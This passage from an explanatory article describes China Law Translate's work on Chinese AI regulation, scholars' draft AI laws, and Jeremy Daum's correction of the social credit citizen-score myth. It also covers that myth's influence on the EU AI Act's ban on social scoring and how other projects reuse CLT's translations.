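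Early approvals supported Daum's prediction. Sun and Zeng report that by 4 September 2023, eleven companies had completed algorithm filings and received approval to offer generative AI to the public. But Schaefer had based her forecast on the draft, and had said that companies would object and that the final text might change. The agencies then relaxed the data requirement that her forecast depended on.

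They largely agreed on the speed of Chinese rule-making. Schaefer compared the regulators to startups that "fail fast and often", and Daum said the regulators could act early because they were willing to retreat later. He said that companies in the United States mostly regulated themselves, and that Twitter's recent change of management had shown how quickly a company could abandon its own standards. He compared the two countries again in a 2025 interview with Evan Peng, *Jeremy Daum on how Beijing is Controlling China’s AI Industry*, which also covered data privacy in China and the future of TikTok.

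### Security requirements

The Interim Measures require providers to take "effective measures" but do not specify how to show that the measures are effective. Technical standards fill part of this gap. Between May and July 2023, according to Sun and Zeng, China's national committee for information security standards (TC260) published plans for 48 recommended standards, three of them on generative AI. In February 2024 the committee issued its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which CSET translated into English.

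Under the document, a provider must check a sample from a source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

### Two scholars' drafts of an AI law

Chinese academics have also drafted complete AI laws. These drafts have no legal force, but a foreign reader who finds one in English can easily mistake it for a government bill. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) has written versions 1.0 to 3.0 of a model law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (August 2023) collected specialists' comments on the first version. A group including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law produced another draft law in March 2024.

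CLT did not produce the known English versions of the scholars' drafts. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, and the model law's drafters translated versions of the CASS text. CSET translated the other draft as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* and credits it to Zhang, Yang and other members of the drafting group. CLT's documented work in this area is on the binding rules and their official drafts.

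Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) explains that version 2.0 of the CASS model law would require a government licence for AI activities on a "negative list", while developers of everything else would only have to register. The aim is to spare most companies the cost and uncertainty of waiting for approval. Zhang Linghan's group instead gives special attention to a category called "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

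The drafts also differ on who pays when AI causes harm. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) compared them with a third draft, from Nanjing University:

- **CASS:** The provider has the burden of proof, and the developer is liable for specific failures, such as inadequate safety testing.
- **Zhang Linghan's group:** The company behind a foundation model (a general model that others build on) is fully liable alongside the companies using it if it knew or should have known about the misuse. Open-source models have exemptions.
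- **Nanjing:** Developers, providers, deployers and users share liability according to their fault, control and contribution to the harm.

If a fraudster used a voice-cloning app built on another company's model, the victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside the app under the CASS text, because the provider would have to defend itself. Under the draft from Zhang Linghan's group, much would depend on whether the model's developer had received warnings about such frauds. The victim could find that hard to learn, but would have a second company to claim against, the developer.

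Both texts address the copyright question that Daum raised. The draft from Zhang Linghan's university would allow training on works that a company obtained legally, as long as the use does not unreasonably harm the rights holders. The CASS model law would let developers of foundation models use published works without permission, but they would have to pay, and authors could opt out. Open-source developers would not have to pay.

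The CASS text also covers AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Their providers would have to let users withdraw an agent's authority and stop what it is doing. Companies that retaliated against employees for reporting safety concerns would pay a penalty of at least twelve months' wages.

Some scholars' drafts influence legislation. According to ChinaFile's contributor, the law professor Zhang Xinbao led an expert draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in 2019 and then took part in the whole legislative process. The 2021 law resembles that draft in some ways. But English readers cannot tell from this which of several competing AI drafts, if any, officials will use. In October 2026 Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of its own draft. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance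 work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small businesses.

### Official legislation in late 2026

China's government has promised an AI law several times. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and it planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee in 2024. Akin Gump noted that the draft was not public. Caixin Global and the legal guide publisher Chambers both describe a later turn away from a single AI law.

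The wording of the plans became more ambitious again in 2026. In March the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council said it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, in the National Law Review's translation. That English phrase could mean one broad statute or a coordinated set of laws. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power, algorithms and cybersecurity among the areas covered, which would fit either reading.

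Meanwhile, courts are dealing with disputes under existing law. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reported that the growing number of cases had increased demands for a comprehensive framework. In September the Supreme People's Court issued its first document on AI disputes. It covers deepfakes, the use of AI to obtain personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and autonomous vehicle accidents, according to *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (Yicai Global, 2026).

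The Standing Committee passed no AI law in its session that ended on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that members ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. The Interim Measures are still in force more than three years after they took effect.

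## Correcting the social credit story, and who uses the translations

China's social credit system is a loose set of blacklists, credit records and regulatory files, and CLT has translated many of the documents behind it. Outside legal circles, Daum is best known for disputing the popular but false claim that the government gives every citizen a national score that falls with bad behaviour and decides who can board a train or get a loan.

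In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence repeated the claim, describing "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Horsley replied in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the system did not exist in the form most people imagined.

### Five systems that became one score

In 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. Foreign reports then treated at least five different things as one.

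| System | Who runs it | Who is in it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Courts | People and companies that can comply with a judgment but refuse | No flights, no seats on the best trains, no private school for their children |
| Financial credit records | The central bank | Borrowers | Lenders can see debts and repayments |
| Regulatory files | Government agencies | Mostly companies | More or fewer inspections, and blacklists for serious violations |
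| Local pilots | Some towns and cities | Residents, often by choice | Mostly small rewards |
| Private scoring products | Companies such as Ant Financial | Customers who opt in | Perks and easier access to credit |

Most of the alarming stories about travel bans come from the court blacklist, which began in 2013. Daum explained it in an interview for China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System* (2018). A person who loses a lawsuit and hides money to avoid paying can end up on the list, and gets off it by paying or proving that they can't. Daum thought the courts had added more than 220,000 people in September 2018 alone.

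The central bank's standard credit report lists debts and assets but gives no score. Horsley notes that the bank's credit centre sells financial credit scores separately, as credit agencies do in other countries. The government also gives every company a "social credit code", which is an ID number for registration and tax, not a grade.

The private products did produce scores. In 2015 the central bank let eight companies prepare to apply for credit reporting licences, and some of them, including Ant Financial's Sesame Credit, were already scoring customers. None of the eight qualified. Daum told The China Project that Sesame Credit mainly measured how much people bought through its sister companies, which is a poor indicator of whether they will repay a loan. He called it a loyalty programme "with amazing swagger" and blamed some of the confusion on the company's publicity.

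A few dozen local governments also ran points schemes for residents. Shanghai had a voluntary app that scored users, but the city's social credit regulation did not mention it. Rewards elsewhere included free lawn mowing. Daum found no real penalties for a low score, though he had heard of one place where high scorers got a larger share of communal farming profits, which presumably left less for everyone else. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, describes the city-run schemes as combining rewards and punishments, so Daum's description may be too mild for some of them.

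### Daum's reading of the documents

Daum began studying social credit as a criminal procedure researcher. He wanted to know whether officials were using it to punish people without going through the courts. He concluded that they were not, and that almost everything he had read about citizen scores was wrong.

Daum set out his case in June 2019, in an online debate organised by the European University Institute. *Untrustworthy* points out that neither the 2014 plan nor any other high-level document on social credit mentions a score for citizens. Its footnotes cite three Chinese legal texts, each with a link to a CLT translation, so readers who don't know Chinese can check the argument.

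Daum mainly argues that penalties follow violations of specific legal duties. He wrote that even the local schemes mostly deducted points for things that were already illegal. A drunk driver, for example, has much more to fear from the criminal conviction than from losing points.

Two draft directories from the State Council's General Office gave Daum more evidence in 2021. One listed the information that agencies could put in social credit files, and the other the penalties. Daum analysed them in the journal China Brief (Van Oudenaren, Daum and colleagues, 2021). Under the drafts, every penalty needed a basis in law or policy documents, and local governments could not go beyond the penalties in their own regulations. Agencies could not record religious faith without an express legal basis. Some local schemes had recorded fare dodging and running red lights, but the draft would count these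 only in serious or malicious cases.

The same article describes a real national rating, which covers companies rather than citizens. Officials grade companies' overall legal compliance as excellent, good, fair or poor, and inspectors spend more time on those with bad records. Daum argues that a single score for everything would be useless for this work. He told The China Project that someone choosing a restaurant wants to know whether the kitchen is clean, and that a grade that also reflects the owner's taxes and how often the chef visits his grandmother doesn't help.

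Daum thought the story spread because people in the West already feared that technology would sort them into digital castes, and "social credit" gave that fear a name. Many of them compared the system to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* that came out before most of it existed. In the 2019 essay he wrote that people were using China as a "blank slate" for their own hypotheticals. He thought this drew attention away from the mass detentions in Xinjiang and made surveillance by Western companies and governments look acceptable by comparison.

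This part of the argument is harder to test than his reading of the documents. In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, collected claims from European parliamentary debates and online comments, including one that people whose score fell to 950 would be sent for re-education. Such claims show that people believed in a system that did not exist, but they do not show that fear of technology at home was the reason. Ordinary distrust of the Chinese government could explain much of that belief.

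Daum does not defend the system as harmless. He accepts that:

- some people learned that they were on a blacklist only after the fact, or could not get off it when they were eligible
- the court blacklist can treat a person who owes a formal apology like a company that refuses to clean up a polluted site
- a chief executive's children can lose their private school places over a company's debt
- Chinese lawyers dispute whether an aviation regulator has any legal power to ban people from flying because of a court debt

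Daum's most important concession is that the social credit system is "no better or worse than the laws it enforces". China has laws that restrict speech, and officials can use the system to enforce those too.

### Can the system be judged apart from the government?

The philosopher Wessel Reijers opened the 2019 debate later published as a working paper, *A Dystopian Future* (Orgad and Reijers 2019). Reijers thought it wrong to judge social credit only by the Chinese government's record of repression. He assessed the general idea of scoring people as citizens, and concluded that it would push them towards conformity and promote dictatorial rule.

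The legal scholar Cristie Ford objected to separating the idea of social credit from the government that runs it. Ford's *Seeing Like an Authoritarian State* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) appeared eight days before Daum's essay, so it was a reply to Reijers, but the objection also applies to Daum. Ford argues that respect for human dignity requires a state to protect basic rights, follow the rule of law and leave people some privacy. A government that did these things would be unlikely to invent a system for rewarding virtue, and written safeguards offer little protection under a government that does not do them. Ford also rejects comparisons with commercial ratings in the West, because a central state has powers that no single company has.

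Ford's essay assumes a broader system than the one Daum describes. Ford takes it to cover people's "honest mentality", meaning their morals and perhaps their thoughts, whereas Daum describes penalties for breaching legal duties. Liav Orgad, who closed the debate in *Social Credit Systems*, expected a compulsory system in 2020 that would score people as citizens, using their purchases, social media contacts and searches. The 2021 directories included no such system. According to MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong*, the government was still trying to write the earlier pilots into law when it released a draft social credit law in 2022.

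Other researchers support Daum on the facts. Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System*, counted 273 blacklists and 154 "redlists", which reward good conduct, across China's provincial-level regions. The lists prioritised law enforcement and industry regulation. Rogier Creemers, a co-founder of DigiChina, also found the system fairly low-tech. But some of the redlists in the 2021 study reward political and moral behaviour. Daum treats moral education as a separate part of social credit with few consequences, and these lists suggest it is less separate than he thought.

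Von Blomberg and Yu found that almost all the people and organisations on public lists of the "untrustworthy" had broken laws or ignored court orders, and that most were companies. This agrees with Daum. But the court cases they studied support Ford's point about the rule of law, because those who thought the authorities had listed them wrongly often got no help from the courts. A construction management company in Hangzhou was listed for 24 months, which effectively ended its business. It lost in three courts because the judges regarded publication as mere disclosure, not punishment. Another company initially won its case against a housing agency that had penalised it without a legal basis, but the appeal court reversed the decision, partly on the grounds that China needed to perfect its system for disciplining untrustworthy behaviour. Some judges did protect companies. A court in Deyang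 ordered an agency to delete a company's record because the agency had not given the company a hearing.

So the requirement of a legal basis is weaker in practice than on paper. Daum told The China Project that officials in Xinjiang first detained people without legal authority, then revised the regulations in an inadequate attempt to justify it. He concluded that Chinese law is worth reading because the government wants to appear to follow it and sometimes responds to criticism based on it. But the government could also rewrite the rules on social credit after breaking them. Horsley, who agrees that no citizen score exists, said that a future one for political purposes "cannot be ruled out".

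### The ban on social scoring in the EU AI Act

The imagined Chinese citizen score may have influenced European law. In 2022 Daum said he had been told that the people planning the EU's AI rules were certain they wanted to ban two things, autonomous weapons and citizen scores like China's. This is hearsay, and the part about weapons does not match the AI Act, which excludes military systems.

The wording of the European Commission's 2021 draft is better evidence. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft banned AI systems that produced "trustworthiness" scores for public authorities, if the scores led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Europeans had read that the Chinese state did exactly this, scoring its citizens' trustworthiness and then keeping them off trains.

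Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, considers the link to China explicit and quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market: "China uses it to control individuals." Breton said this in June 2023, two years after the draft, so the quote shows how the Commission defended the ban but not what its officials had in mind when they wrote it. The quote and the draft's wording together make Chinese influence on the ban likely, though not certain.

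Genicot traces Europe's own law on automated decisions to a 1970 French health ministry system that used data such as parents' occupations to identify children at risk of disability. The system was more likely to pick out poor families, and the criticism contributed to a 1978 French law that restricted decisions based only on automated profiles.

The ban then moved away from the Chinese example. Data protection authorities suggested extending it to private companies, and the EU's member states and parliament agreed. The final Act of 2024 no longer mentions trustworthiness. It bans AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and cause the kinds of unfair treatment described in the draft. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if lenders use relevant data and treat people proportionately, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU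 AI Act*.

Before the Act was final, Brussee told MIT Technology Review that the EU was "essentially banning thin air". That was a fair criticism if the aim was to stop a Chinese-style citizen score, but the final ban could affect European welfare agencies and companies. The ban would probably miss the main parts of the real Chinese system. It protects only people, so it does not cover the company ratings, and a court does not need AI to keep a list of debtors.

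### Who uses CLT's translations

The best evidence that CLT's work matters to others is that they reuse it. AGORA, which Georgetown's CSET runs through its Emerging Technology Observatory, uses CLT's translations of the deep synthesis rules, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures, three of the four main sets of Chinese AI rules issued between 2021 and 2025. CSET has its own translators, so it could have replaced these texts if it had thought them inadequate. But AGORA's readers also get CLT's mistakes, such as the mistranslation of "scale" as "models" in the Interim Measures.

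DigiChina uses CLT less directly. Its editors consulted CLT's versions for at least two translations, the Data Security Law and the draft generative AI rules, and they send readers to CLT for the final deep synthesis rules. DigiChina's translators could read the Chinese themselves, so their use of CLT is a good sign of its quality, but it does not show how many of CLT's word choices they adopted.

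Citations are the weakest evidence that people use the translations, because many of them concern Daum's opinions rather than CLT's translations. China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China’s Social Credit System* (2018) contrasted his work with sensational coverage. New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ, 2021) drew on his argument about misreporting, and *The Global Age of Algorithm* cites him on who ends up on blacklists. He also gave an interview to The Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers*. Quoting a rule in CLT's wording, as ChinaTalk did with the generative AI draft, is better evidence that someone used the translation. Government use is hard to trace because officials can read a translation without citing it.

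Several other projects translate Chinese texts on AI, and they choose different material.

| Project | What it translates | Who translates | Funding or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | Public law of all kinds, including drafts | Daum and volunteers | Unclear |
| DigiChina | Laws and policies on digital technology | Specialists, with an editor | Stanford University |
| CSET | Technology laws, plans and standards of interest to US policymakers | Staff and outside translators | Mostly grants, including $55 million from Open Philanthropy at its founding |
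| Concordia AI | Texts on AI safety and governance | Its own researchers | A social enterprise in Beijing |
| ChinAI | Chinese articles and reports about AI | Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, and contributors | Voluntary subscriptions |

Of the five, CLT covers the widest range of law. A reader can follow a term from an AI rule into a law on minors or criminal procedure on the same site, which helps when the AI rule depends on that law. DigiChina prints the Chinese text below some of its translations, so bilingual readers can find errors quickly. CSET is more useful for technical standards, and Concordia AI for proposals from Chinese academics. ChinAI is the best of them for following what Chinese engineers, journalists and scholars say to each other about AI, which rarely appears in legal texts.

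CLT and CSET were still producing translations in 2026, when CLT translated the April measures on human-like AI services and CSET translated the amended Cybersecurity Law. It is less clear how regularly the other three still publish new translations.

None of this shows that readers understand Chinese rules better. A database can copy a translation that few people open, and a journalist can quote one article and misread the rest. To test understanding, researchers would need to compare what people believe about a rule before and after they read the translation, or compare CLT readers with people who read only news reports.

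Social credit is the closest thing to such a test, and the result is discouraging. CLT's translation of the 2014 plan was online by 2019, four years before Breton cited China to justify the EU's ban. By early 2022 Daum had "given up that dream" of dispelling the myth. He said jokes about losing social credit points had by then spread to the Chinese internet, among people who knew the points did not exist.
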